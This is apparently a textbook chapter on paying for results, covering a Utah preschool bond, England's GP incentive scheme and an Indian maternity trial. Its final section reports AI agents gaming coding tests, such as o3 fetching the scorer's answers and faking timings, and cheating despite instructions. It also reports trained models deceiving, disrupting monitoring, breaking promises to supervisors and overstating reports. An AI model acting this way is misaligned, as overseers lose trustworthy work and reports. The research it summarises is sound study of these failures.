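In a social impact bond, private investors pay for a service in advance and get their money back, with a return, if the service meets agreed targets. Meehan (2013) describes one of the first in the United States, in which the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker paid for a planned 3,500 more preschool places in Utah's Granite school district, at $7 million over five years. PBS's *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don't* reports that the district, the investors, the charity United Way and an evaluator at Utah State University agreed to measure success by counting the "at-risk" children who stayed out of special education once they started school.

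The district tested children to identify those likely to need special education. For each of them, the investors would receive 95 percent of the money saved in every year, from kindergarten to sixth grade, in which the child did not need it (*Pay for Preschool Success* (2015) sets out the rule). With s for the yearly cost of special education per child, this amounts to

payment = 0.95 × s × (children flagged − flagged children in special education).

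Bellwether's *Stone Soup* reports that 595 children attended in the first year and that the test had flagged 110 of them. Only one of the 110 went into special education in kindergarten. VCPost's *Goldman Sachs' social impact investment showed successful result in Utah* (2015) puts the savings at $281,550 and the payment at $267,473, with further payments to follow if the children stayed out of special education in later years.

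The rule assumes that all 110 would have needed special education without preschool. The New York Times asked nine specialists in early education to review the scheme, and concluded that Goldman and the state had significantly overstated the effect. Parents' Coalition's *Success Metrics Questioned in School Program Funded by Goldman* (2015) reproduces part of the Times report. The specialists doubted the 99 percent success rate partly because better-funded preschools had achieved far lower rates. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Researchers Question Success of Utah Social-Impact Bond* (2015) also reports this criticism.

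The results for the 485 children whom the test had not flagged give another reason for doubt. Six of them, or 1.2 percent, went into special education, compared with 0.9 percent of the flagged children. Either preschool eliminated a very large difference between the two groups, or the test was poor at predicting who would need special education. Because all 595 children attended the preschool, their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

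The assumption greatly affects the price. If 20 of the 110 children would have needed special education without preschool, the preschool kept 19 of them out of it and saved about $49,000, while the investors received $267,473. If the preschool had achieved nothing, the other 90 children would still have counted as successes, and the investors would have collected about $221,000.

Supporters of the bond wanted to do more than save money on these children. Bond Case Briefs' *Goldman Sachs Social Impact Bond Pays Off in Utah* (2015) describes it as a way to show legislators that early education is cost-effective, and Utah's governor called it a model for financing public projects. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a research organisation that had featured the bond in a newsletter, considered printing a correction after the criticism. It decided not to because it found the story "more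 complex", especially on the choice of indicator and the programme's aims. These are reasonable points about the value of the preschool, which had won a federal award before the investors arrived, but they do not support the figure of 109. An inflated estimate of the savings was also a poor way to convince legislators that preschool pays for itself, if that was the aim.

### Finding each fault

False reports, a changed mix of clients and the lack of a comparison group can all inflate the same reported gain. Suppose a state starts paying clinics for abstinence, and the reported abstinence rate rises from 40 to 60 percent. Before the contract, half the clients were severe cases, and 20 percent of them became abstinent. The other half were milder cases, and 60 percent of them did.

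An auditor interviews and tests a random sample of former clients and finds that the true abstinence rate is now 55 percent. Severe cases have fallen to 35 percent of clients, and 29 percent of severe cases become abstinent, compared with 69 percent of milder ones. If the clinics still had equal numbers of severe and milder cases, their rate would be 49 percent. Over the same period, the rate for an unchanged mix of clients rose by 4 points at similar clinics without the contract.

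| Source of the 20-point rise | Points | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 5 | Independent checks on a random sample of clients |
| Fewer severe cases | 6 | Results recalculated for the old mix of clients |
| Improvement that would have happened anyway | 4 | A comparison group |
| Effect of the contract on treatment | 5 | What remains |

None of these checks can replace the others. An auditor could have confirmed that all 109 children in Utah were in ordinary classes without learning anything about the preschool's effect. A thorough audit of individual claims can miss selective recording if each claim is true on the day the provider chose to make it. The buyer can prevent this only by fixing the measurement date in advance or looking at the client's whole history.

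Recalculating the results for the old mix of patients works only if the clinics recorded severity honestly, and it cannot show what happened to people the clinics no longer treat. To find that out, an evaluator has to follow everyone who applied, including those the clinics refused or referred elsewhere. A lottery among applicants addresses both the change in mix and the need for a comparison group, provided the evaluator counts every applicant in the group the lottery assigned them to. Utah could have held one if more flagged children had applied than the preschool could take.

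Paying on the difference between two groups would expose investors to more luck. Suppose that 22 of 110 flagged children would need special education without preschool, and that preschool cuts this by a quarter, to 16 or 17. If one group of 110 attended preschool and a similar group did not, the expected difference would be five or six children, and chance would typically shift it by about as much. Investors in a worthwhile preschool could easily be paid nothing one year and twice what they deserved the next, so Utah would have needed to combine several years of results before paying.

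## Paying for actions in English general practice and Indian maternity care

Utah paid for children who stayed out of special education without knowing whether preschool had kept them out. A buyer that pays for an action, such as a doctor checking a diabetic patient's feet, only has to establish that the action took place. But it has to be right that foot checks prevent harm, and it still relies on somebody's record of the check.

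The UK's National Health Service (NHS) has paid family doctors in this way since 2004 under the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). Roland and Guthrie (2016), in *Quality and Outcomes Framework*, write that it was the world's largest health-related pay-for-performance scheme when it launched. Most general practices are small, doctor-owned organisations that contract with the NHS. QOF originally provided 20 to 25 percent of their income, compared with an average award of 7 percent for American job training centres.

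Despite its name, QOF pays largely for recorded actions, such as checks, prescriptions and vaccinations. It also pays for some intermediate outcomes, such as the share of patients whose blood pressure is below a set level, because research links them to strokes and heart attacks. But a practice earns nothing directly when a patient avoids a stroke.

### Points, thresholds and exclusions

Each measure, or indicator, carries a number of points, which the NHS converts into money. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) gives the formula:

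points earned = points available × (achievement − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold).

Achievement is the percentage of eligible patients who received the care or reached the target. One indicator is worth up to 41 points for controlling blood pressure in people under 80 with heart disease or a past stroke, with thresholds of 40 and 90 percent. A practice that controls it in 75 of 100 eligible patients earns 41 × (75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 28.7 points. Each additional patient adds 0.82 points up to the 90th, and the last ten patients add nothing.

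Doctors can exclude a patient from the calculation if the treatment is unsuitable, or if the patient declines it, does not reply to two invitations, or joined the practice or was diagnosed too recently. For a few indicators, they can also exclude a patient if a specialist service is unavailable. Without this rule, doctors would lose money over things they cannot control, and would have a reason to press treatment on people who are dying or do not want it.

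Exclusions can only raise a practice's score, because an excluded patient who reaches the target still counts as a success. If the practice in the example excludes ten of the 25 patients whose blood pressure is too high, its achievement becomes 75 / 90 = 83.3 percent, and it earns 35.5 points instead of 28.7. The higher payment is fair if those ten patients cannot tolerate any more medicine, but if the doctors have given up on them, the practice is being paid more for parking them.

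NHS England forbids blanket exclusions and tells doctors to record a reason for each patient they exclude. Officials can check those reasons against a sample of patient records. Invitations must address the patient by name, so a notice in the waiting room does not count. Even so, a practice can exclude someone after two unanswered invitations sent a week apart.

In the scheme's first year, the typical English practice excluded 6 percent of patients, and 1 percent of practices excluded more than 15 percent. Doran and colleagues (2006) found that the exclusion rate was the strongest predictor of a practice's reported achievement. Part of that link is arithmetic, as the example shows. The researchers could not tell whether the practices with high rates had sound clinical reasons. By 2008/09 the median exclusion rate was 2.7 percent for indicators that required only a measurement and 10 percent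 for those that required a treatment. We would expect that difference if doctors were mostly using the rule as intended, because far more people are unsuited to a particular drug than to having their blood pressure taken.

*Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2008) describes Doran's later research, which found that practices rarely excluded patients to disguise missed targets. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a 2025 review of earlier reviews, reports that doctors were slightly more likely to exclude patients who were older or poorer or had several illnesses, and that these patients were more likely to die in the following year. The deaths are not evidence of abuse, because the same pattern would appear whether doctors properly excluded the terminally ill or neglected the very sick.

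The payment thresholds may leave out more patients than abuse of exclusions does. A practice that excludes ten of 100 patients and treats 81 of the other 90 reaches 90 percent and collects the full payment, so it earns nothing more by treating the last nine. *Mind the gap* (2008) proposes raising every upper threshold to 100 percent, since practices have already excluded unsuitable patients. This would give doctors a reason to treat the last nine, but also a stronger reason to exclude them.

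### Effects on care and deaths

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed 30 studies of what happened when the NHS introduced or withdrew payments. For 11 of them, they could compare recorded care with the level expected if the earlier trend had continued. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

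| Kind of care | One year after payment began | Three years after it began | One year after payment ended | Three years after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex checks, such as diabetic foot screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
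| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| All rewarded care | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |

Recorded care improved quickly, but after three years it was little better than the earlier trend would have produced. The payments may have achieved more than this comparison suggests, because care was already improving before 2004 and could not have kept improving at the same rate forever. Suppose practices checked 70 percent of diabetic patients' feet and the figure was rising by 5 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 85 percent after three years. If practices reached 84 percent with the payment, the payment would appear to have lowered the figure by 1 point. But if they would have reached only 78 percent without it, the payment added 6 points. Ho and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated the effect for this reason.

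They also report one study of 19 kinds of care that QOF never rewarded. These stayed on their earlier trend for a year, but after three years the median was 1.9 points below that trend, and 4.3 points below for simple checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts a decline when only some tasks earn money, though this one was small. Some unrewarded care improved. For example, when practices earned money for giving advice on smoking to one group of patients, they also gave more of it to other patients.

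Good primary care can prevent some hospital admissions, and these fell for the conditions QOF covered. By the third year they were 7.7 percent lower than expected from the trend in unrelated admissions, although other policies may have contributed. Deaths from these conditions did not fall faster than in a matched group of other countries. The rewarded actions may still have been useful. Many practices were already performing them at high rates, and a few extra points of recorded care would be hard to detect in national death rates.

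Some of the recorded improvement was probably not real. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year, and clustered at the payment target. These indicators use the patient's last reading in the period, so a doctor could retake a high reading until a lower one appeared. American training centres did much the same when they held files open until a client had a job.

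### Withdrawing the payments

In 2014 the NHS stopped paying English practices for 12 indicators. Minchin, Roland and colleagues, in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, compared these with six that kept their payments. Recorded care fell for all 12 in the first year, and the Jersey Evening Post reports that it was still lower after three years. By then thyroid tests for people with an underactive thyroid had fallen by about a tenth, and tests of long-term blood sugar for people with serious mental illness by more than a third. Four of the six indicators that kept their payments had no clinically important change.

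A fall in laboratory tests is stronger evidence of reduced care than a fall in recorded lifestyle advice. A doctor who stops ticking the box for advice may still be giving it, whereas laboratories keep their own records of tests. Isles (2018) reports in *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* that the researchers drew this distinction themselves.

Scotland abolished QOF in 2016 to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time for patients, but continued to collect data on some of the indicators. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 of them with the same indicators in England, where payment continued. Three years later, ten had fallen significantly relative to England. The relative fall was 40.2 percentage points for recorded care plans for people with serious mental illness,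 22.8 for foot screening, and 13.7 for blood pressure control among people with high blood pressure. Flu vaccination and the use of drugs to prevent blood clots in people with heart disease did not change significantly.

The figure for blood pressure control is hard to interpret because a patient with no reading counts as a failure. Suppose doctors measure 90 of 100 patients and find that 80 have controlled blood pressure. If they later measure only 75, and the same proportion pass, the recorded rate falls from 80 to 67 percent even though no one's blood pressure has changed. The missing readings still matter, because without them doctors cannot tell who needs treatment. The indicators also don't measure what Scottish doctors did with the time they saved.

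Payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation, so that they did less after it ended than if it had never begun. Morales and colleagues report results that fit this explanation from a separate English scheme for detecting problem drinking. Screening did not increase when payment began in 2008, but fell below its 2008 level when payment ended in 2015. For the QOF indicators where Ho and colleagues could compare the start and end of payment directly, the median gain after three years was 1.4 points and the median loss was 3.9. The way they estimated the gains could also explain that difference.

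The consequences may be milder when practices give up the targets but keep the money. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, local health officials let practices leave QOF without a financial penalty and join a local incentive scheme that encouraged more holistic care. Twenty-nine of 36 practices did so. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found a small but statistically significant reduction in performance. These practices chose to leave and still had other incentives, so they are not a close comparison with Scotland.

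### QOF in 2025 and 2026

QOF remains a voluntary scheme in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to Primary Care IT's *Quality Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, NHS England retired a group of indicators for 2025/26 while protecting the income attached to them, and moved the scheme's focus towards preventing cardiovascular disease. The BMA, the doctors' union, reports in *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026) that NHS England imposed further changes for 2026/27 after the union's committee for English practices rejected the contract offer.

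The English scheme, QOF, now has 582 points. Pulse's *GP contract to include QOF ‘refinements’ and additional points worth £25m* values 18 new points for obesity care at about £25 million. At that rate, all 582 points would be worth roughly £800 million, or about 6 percent of the £13.9 billion in total contract funding reported in BMA's *GP contract changes England 2026/27*. QOF is therefore a much weaker incentive than it was in 2004.

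Some of the changes alter which actions the NHS treats as good care. Practices now earn points when patients with one type of heart failure receive four recommended kinds of drug, and when people with diabetes receive all eight recommended checks. NHS England has also removed moderately and severely frail patients from the main targets for high blood pressure, so doctors no longer have to exclude them one by one.

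Practices can now earn points for improvement on three childhood vaccination indicators. Improvement starts to count at 5 percentage points above the practice's average for the previous two years, and the practice is scored on either improvement or the usual thresholds, whichever pays more. One of the indicators has thresholds of 86 and 96 percent. A practice that raised its rate on it from 50 to 60 percent would previously have earned nothing, but now earns 5 of the 18 points. A practice that goes from 82 to 85 percent still earns nothing, because it has neither reached 86 percent nor improved by 5 percentage points.

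### The Karnataka trial

QOF's history cannot show whether the NHS would have done better to pay for healthier patients, because no group of practices had such a contract. Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, compared the two kinds of payment in a randomised trial of maternity care in rural Karnataka, in southern India. The trial ran from 2012 to 2014 and included 135 private providers, most of them doctors. Of these, 38 were paid for following recommended practice, 53 were paid for the health of mothers and babies, and 44 were a control group with no performance payment. All three groups received the same clinical guidelines and small payments for taking part.

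The process contract covered care during pregnancy and childbirth, newborn care, and advice to mothers about their own and their babies' health. For childbirth care, a provider earned 750 rupees for each percentage point above 65 percent in the share of recommended actions it took. The outcome contract covered severe bleeding after birth, infection, pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy) and newborn deaths. A provider earned 850 rupees for each percentage point its rate of severe bleeding was below 35 percent, and 15,000 rupees if no newborn died. Under either contract, a provider could earn up to about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), slightly more than 15 percent of a specialist's annual salary.

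Results came from interviews with 2,895 mothers rather than from providers' own reports. Interviewers visited the mothers one to three weeks after they gave birth and asked about their symptoms and care. To help choose the questions, Mohanan and colleagues had nurses observe 150 births and then checked what those mothers could accurately recall. They did not tell providers the exact questions. They also surveyed about 75 households around each clinic to check whether providers had sent risky patients elsewhere or left bad outcomes off their patient lists. Any such manipulation would cancel the contract.

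In the control group, 36.5 percent of mothers had severe bleeding. The rate was 8.4 percentage points lower under the process contract and 7.4 points lower under the outcome contract, with standard errors of just under 3 points. Both contracts clearly reduced bleeding, but the trial could have missed a difference of a few points between them. Neither detectably changed the other three outcomes. Providers have little control over pre-eclampsia, and newborn deaths were too rare for a trial of this size to estimate the effect on them precisely.

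It is less clear how the process contract worked. Providers on it did not score detectably higher in any of the five areas of care that earned them money. In an analysis they had not planned, Mohanan and colleagues found that both groups were about 7 percentage points more likely to stock drugs that reduce bleeding, but these estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level.

Providers in both paid groups showed no sign of cream-skimming. Their patients had a higher predicted risk of complications than the control group's patients. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that better care attracted riskier patients, though they could not test this. But providers on the outcome contract gave mothers less advice about caring for newborns. The contract paid for newborn survival, but many providers had thought before the trial that newborn deaths depended mainly on care at home, so they may not have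 expected this advice to earn them anything. Providers paid directly for giving the advice did not cut back on it.

On average, the outcome contract paid providers 56,812 rupees and the process contract paid 13,850. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that the gap may partly compensate providers for risk. But they set both pay scales without knowing how providers would respond, so the gap is weak evidence of how much extra providers would have demanded. Some of the outcome money also paid for results that would have happened anyway. About 1.2 percent of newborns in the control group died, and interviewers reached about 21 mothers per provider. If deaths were spread evenly, the chance of no deaths among 21 births would be 0.988²¹, or about 78 percent. Most providers could therefore expect to collect the 15,000 rupees for having no deaths without changing anything, and that is more than the average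 process payment.

### Skill and the better contract

About 60 percent of the providers had advanced training in obstetrics or a related field. The table shows the estimated change in severe bleeding for each group, in percentage points, compared with similarly qualified providers in the control group. Standard errors are in brackets where Mohanan and colleagues report them.

| | Paid for actions | Paid for outcomes |
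|---|---|---|
| Less qualified providers | −5.2 (4.3) | −0.7 (4.4) |
| Better qualified providers | −10.6 | −10.1 |
| Difference | −5.4 (5.4) | −9.4 (5.2) |

Under the outcome contract, the better qualified providers reduced bleeding by about 9 points more than the others. The difference under the process contract was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Outcome payment also made better qualified providers 36 points more likely to say they had tried a new method, while process payment had no clear effect. But in the control group, better qualified providers were 45 points less likely than the others to report a new method, so the outcome contract mostly closed that gap.

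The evidence for a difference by skill is weak. The 9-point gap is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it loses significance once the analysis adjusts for the better equipment in some clinics. In the version published in 2021, Mohanan and colleagues wrote only that better qualified providers "may have performed better" under outcome contracts. Bleeding fell by about 10 points among these providers under both contracts, so even taken at face value, the figures do not show that they did better when paid for outcomes than when paid for actions. The contracts differed mainly in their results for less qualified providers, who achieved almost no reduction when paid for outcomes.

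An invented example shows why skill might matter. Suppose drug A prevents 30 of every 100 cases of severe bleeding in four clinics out of five, but none in the fifth, where the refrigerator is unreliable and the drug spoils. Drug B prevents 20 everywhere. A buyer that doesn't know which clinics have bad refrigerators pays everyone to use drug A, and prevents an average of 24 cases. If it pays for outcomes instead, a skilled provider chooses the right drug for the clinic, for an average of 28. An unskilled provider who picks at random averages 22. With s as the share of providers who are skilled, outcome payment prevents

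28s + 22(1 − s) = 22 + 6s

cases on average, which is more than 24 if over a third of providers are skilled. But if the buyer finds out which clinics have bad refrigerators, it can pay for drug B there and prevent 28 cases whether or not the providers are skilled.

According to *Input-based versus Output-based Incentive Contracts in Health Care* (Mohanan, Miller and colleagues, 2016), paying for actions is therefore best when the buyer knows how well each action works and can verify it. Bleeding after birth met the first condition fairly well, because international guidelines already identified effective drugs.

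The process contract relied on the guidelines in force in 2009, which recommended massaging the mother's abdomen after delivery. The World Health Organization stopped recommending this as standard practice in 2012. Providers on the process contract still did it about 7 percentage points more often than the control group, while providers on the outcome contract did not do it more often. The 7-point estimate is also significant only at the 10 percent level.

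The outcome contract also depended on the interviews with mothers. Clinicians often underestimate how much blood a patient has lost, by about a third in one study that Mohanan and colleagues cite, so providers' own records would have been unreliable even if everyone was honest. If those records had determined payment, a provider could have earned 8,500 rupees by writing down a bleeding rate of 25 percent instead of 35. In Maine, where clinicians did report their own results, researchers found evidence of misreporting. We cannot tell from the Karnataka trial whether better qualified providers, if they had reported their own results, would have used their skill to treat patients or to write convincing records.

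## AI agents trained on results alone

Interviewers in the Karnataka trial had to visit nearly 3,000 mothers to find out how they and their babies had fared. Developers who train an AI system to write software can check its results far more easily, by running each program through a set of tests that compare its outputs with the right answers. Much of the evidence on how outcome rewards affect AI systems therefore comes from programming.

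A *coding agent* is an AI model that can read files, edit them and run commands on a computer. To train one, a developer collects a large number of tasks, such as faulty programs with a description of each fault and tests that the repaired program should pass. The agent can read some of the tests while it works, and the developer may hide others until it has finished. The agent attempts each task several times, and scoring software gives an attempt 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In one common method, the training program then compares each attempt with the others:

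adjustment = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts at that task.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Training makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and those in the six failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. Every choice in an attempt gets the same weight, so if a successful attempt included a pointless detour or passed the tests by a trick, training reinforces that too.

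Developers like this method because nobody has to know how to repair the program. Prendergast made a similar argument for paying the manager in Armenia on results. Running the tests takes little compute, so the agent can practise on a huge scale. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that many evaluations over the past year have found agents making progress on AI research tasks where success is easy to verify. It adds that in much of AI research, success is not easy to verify.

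Cheating can spread quickly under this kind of training. Suppose an agent's honest attempts at a task succeed 30 percent of the time, while a trick that fools the tests works 90 percent of the time. At first, the agent uses the trick in 1 percent of attempts. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of using the trick by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. After four rounds the agent uses it 45 percent of the time, and after six rounds 88 percent. Real training is less regular, but the agent needs no initial tendency to cheat beyond occasionally stumbling on the trick.

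### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reports on its own tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program fetched the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. The models earned no reward for their scores on METR's tasks, so METR treats the cheating as a habit they had learned in training.

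An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or at least 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests cheating was more common on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to get around and may have given o3 the idea of cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

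METR looked for cheating by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having a second AI model read the records of each run. People then checked the runs that either method had flagged. When METR tried both methods on runs by an older model, inspecting high scores revealed three cases and the second model found four. Two cases were found by both methods, so the total was five. If each method missed cases independently of the other, the best estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. But a well-hidden trick is probably hard for either method to find, so METR may have missed more than one case.

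The agent that steered its boat in circles in the racing game did not recognize that its designers wanted it to finish the race, but o3 did recognize what the user wanted on many of METR's tasks. When METR asked whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently judged that its tricks were what the user intended.

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, adding different instructions to one task and running each version 20 times. Rogero (2026) reports the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

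| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With only 20 runs per version, each figure has a standard error of 5 to 10 percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance. Still, o3 planned to cheat in most runs whatever the instruction. METR acknowledges that the Alzheimer's story may have looked contrived, and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

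People who attempt METR's tasks also earn more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one case in which someone cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so. METR thinks they might have tried cleverer tricks if the easy ones had been unavailable.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Other researchers have designed tasks on which cheating is easier to count. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 set of coding tasks by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, uses tests that contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a list in ascending order when the test accepts only descending order. An agent that follows the instructions will always fail, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate. According to Rogero, more capable models generally cheated more on these tasks, with Anthropic's Claude models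 as the exception. The rate covers only tasks that an agent can't pass honestly, so it doesn't measure how often the agent cheats in ordinary work.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks: tests that the agent could not see, an AI judge that read its work, and a check for changes to the test files. The researchers observed explicit cheating by two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little. One likely reason is that an agent that makes an honest mistake also fails hidden tests, so a failure doesn't prove cheating. Hidden tests may still be useful in training, where a developer mainly needs to avoid rewarding bad programs.

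A third benchmark, by Kunvar Thaman in 2026, suggests that agents' exploits are often not accidental. Rogero reports that in 72 percent of the cheating episodes, the model wrote out a rationale for the exploit, often describing it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Thaman also found that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to cheat more, and that some models that did not cheat on the standard tasks did so on harder versions.

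### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. In a study published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods would work. The model learned to cheat. Rogero reports that it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the training had not rewarded any of these.

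Anthropic then trained the model further using people's judgements of its answers, a standard way to make models helpful and harmless. This removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who had tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which they told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. One explanation is that a model learns to disregard what people want when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it has permission to cheat. Rogero says the reasons are poorly understood and that later work has found gaps in the method. Inoculation prompting also leaves the developer with an agent that cheats on tests, so it can only be part of a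 solution.

Other researchers who looked for the same spread have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports reproducing some of it with openly available training tasks and similar tricks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on a large and varied set of programming tasks that they could cheat on. Neither model developed egregious misconduct. Both learned through reinforcement learning alone, while Anthropic's model had first received information about cheating, which may have influenced what it learned.

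### Learning what the scorer wants

Beyond specific tricks, an agent could learn the more general strategy of working out what the scoring system, or *grader*, rewards and doing that. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one that wants to help, so developers cannot tell them apart with ordinary tests.

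Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety company Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in programs and users who preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

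grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them.

If the first copy used double quotes in 70 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Giving the grader and users opposite preferences matters because a helpful model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers also tested two other features of programming style, and cases where the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

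To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports results for a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. That version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

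The main experiment used versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. How the versions chose between users and developers changed much less, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

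The researchers then replaced programming style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could not complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
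|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The 87 percent figure is close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so the biggest change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. This could somewhat reassure a developer, because a model that seeks reward will be honest if it thinks honesty scores well. But that honesty may not last if the model concludes that nobody is grading.

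These results come from one training run, and released models also go through safety training. Højmark and colleagues found that the trend varied between sets of tasks, and they could not rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, LessWrong, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is much less capable than o3, so it may have been less able to reason about its grader, but differences in training could also explain the result.

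Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, including reward-seeking. Suppose training rewards an agent 1,000 times. If all the tasks are of one kind, a habit suited to them and the general strategy of working out what the grader checks could each be rewarded 1,000 times, and the habit will probably win if it was more common at the start. If the tasks are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each specialised habit can be rewarded only ten times, while the general strategy can still be rewarded 1,000 times.

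*Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model. The less likely the model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied the training has to be before that reasoning takes over. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, which implies a relationship of the form

variety needed = c × p^(−k),

where p is the initial probability of reasoning about reward and c and k are positive constants. If k were 1, a model that was ten times less likely to reason this way at the start would need ten times as much variety.

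But working out what the user wants also helps with every kind of task, so varied training can favour it over specialised habits too. Varied training gives reward-seeking an advantage over helpfulness only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, so much depends on how often the grader makes mistakes.

### Reports that overstate the results

Many tasks end in a written report instead of a program, and no simple test can check whether the report's conclusions are justified. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes such a task, which the research group Epoch AI gave to two models. They had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

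A buyer who read only the write-ups would have overrated the work, just as Maine did when clinicians exaggerated their clients' progress. But Epoch's experiment did not test why the models exaggerated. They may have learned to do it from training that rewards impressive reports, or they may have misjudged weak evidence, as people do.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that rewards can cause this. Rosu and Wang trained a small Claude model as an auditor to investigate other AI models and report bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were. They then hid a bad behaviour in the model under investigation and graded the auditor with a simple pass or fail. Both rewards led to hacking, with the auditor learning to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

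Rosu and Wang then changed the reward. An AI judge compared two investigations of the same model and chose the better one, and half of the training used models with nothing to hide. An auditor that always raised an alarm would now do badly on half its cases. The new auditor scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. It also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms. The reward still depended on the auditor's finished work, so the researchers had greatly reduced the problem without giving up outcome rewards.

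### Repairing the tests

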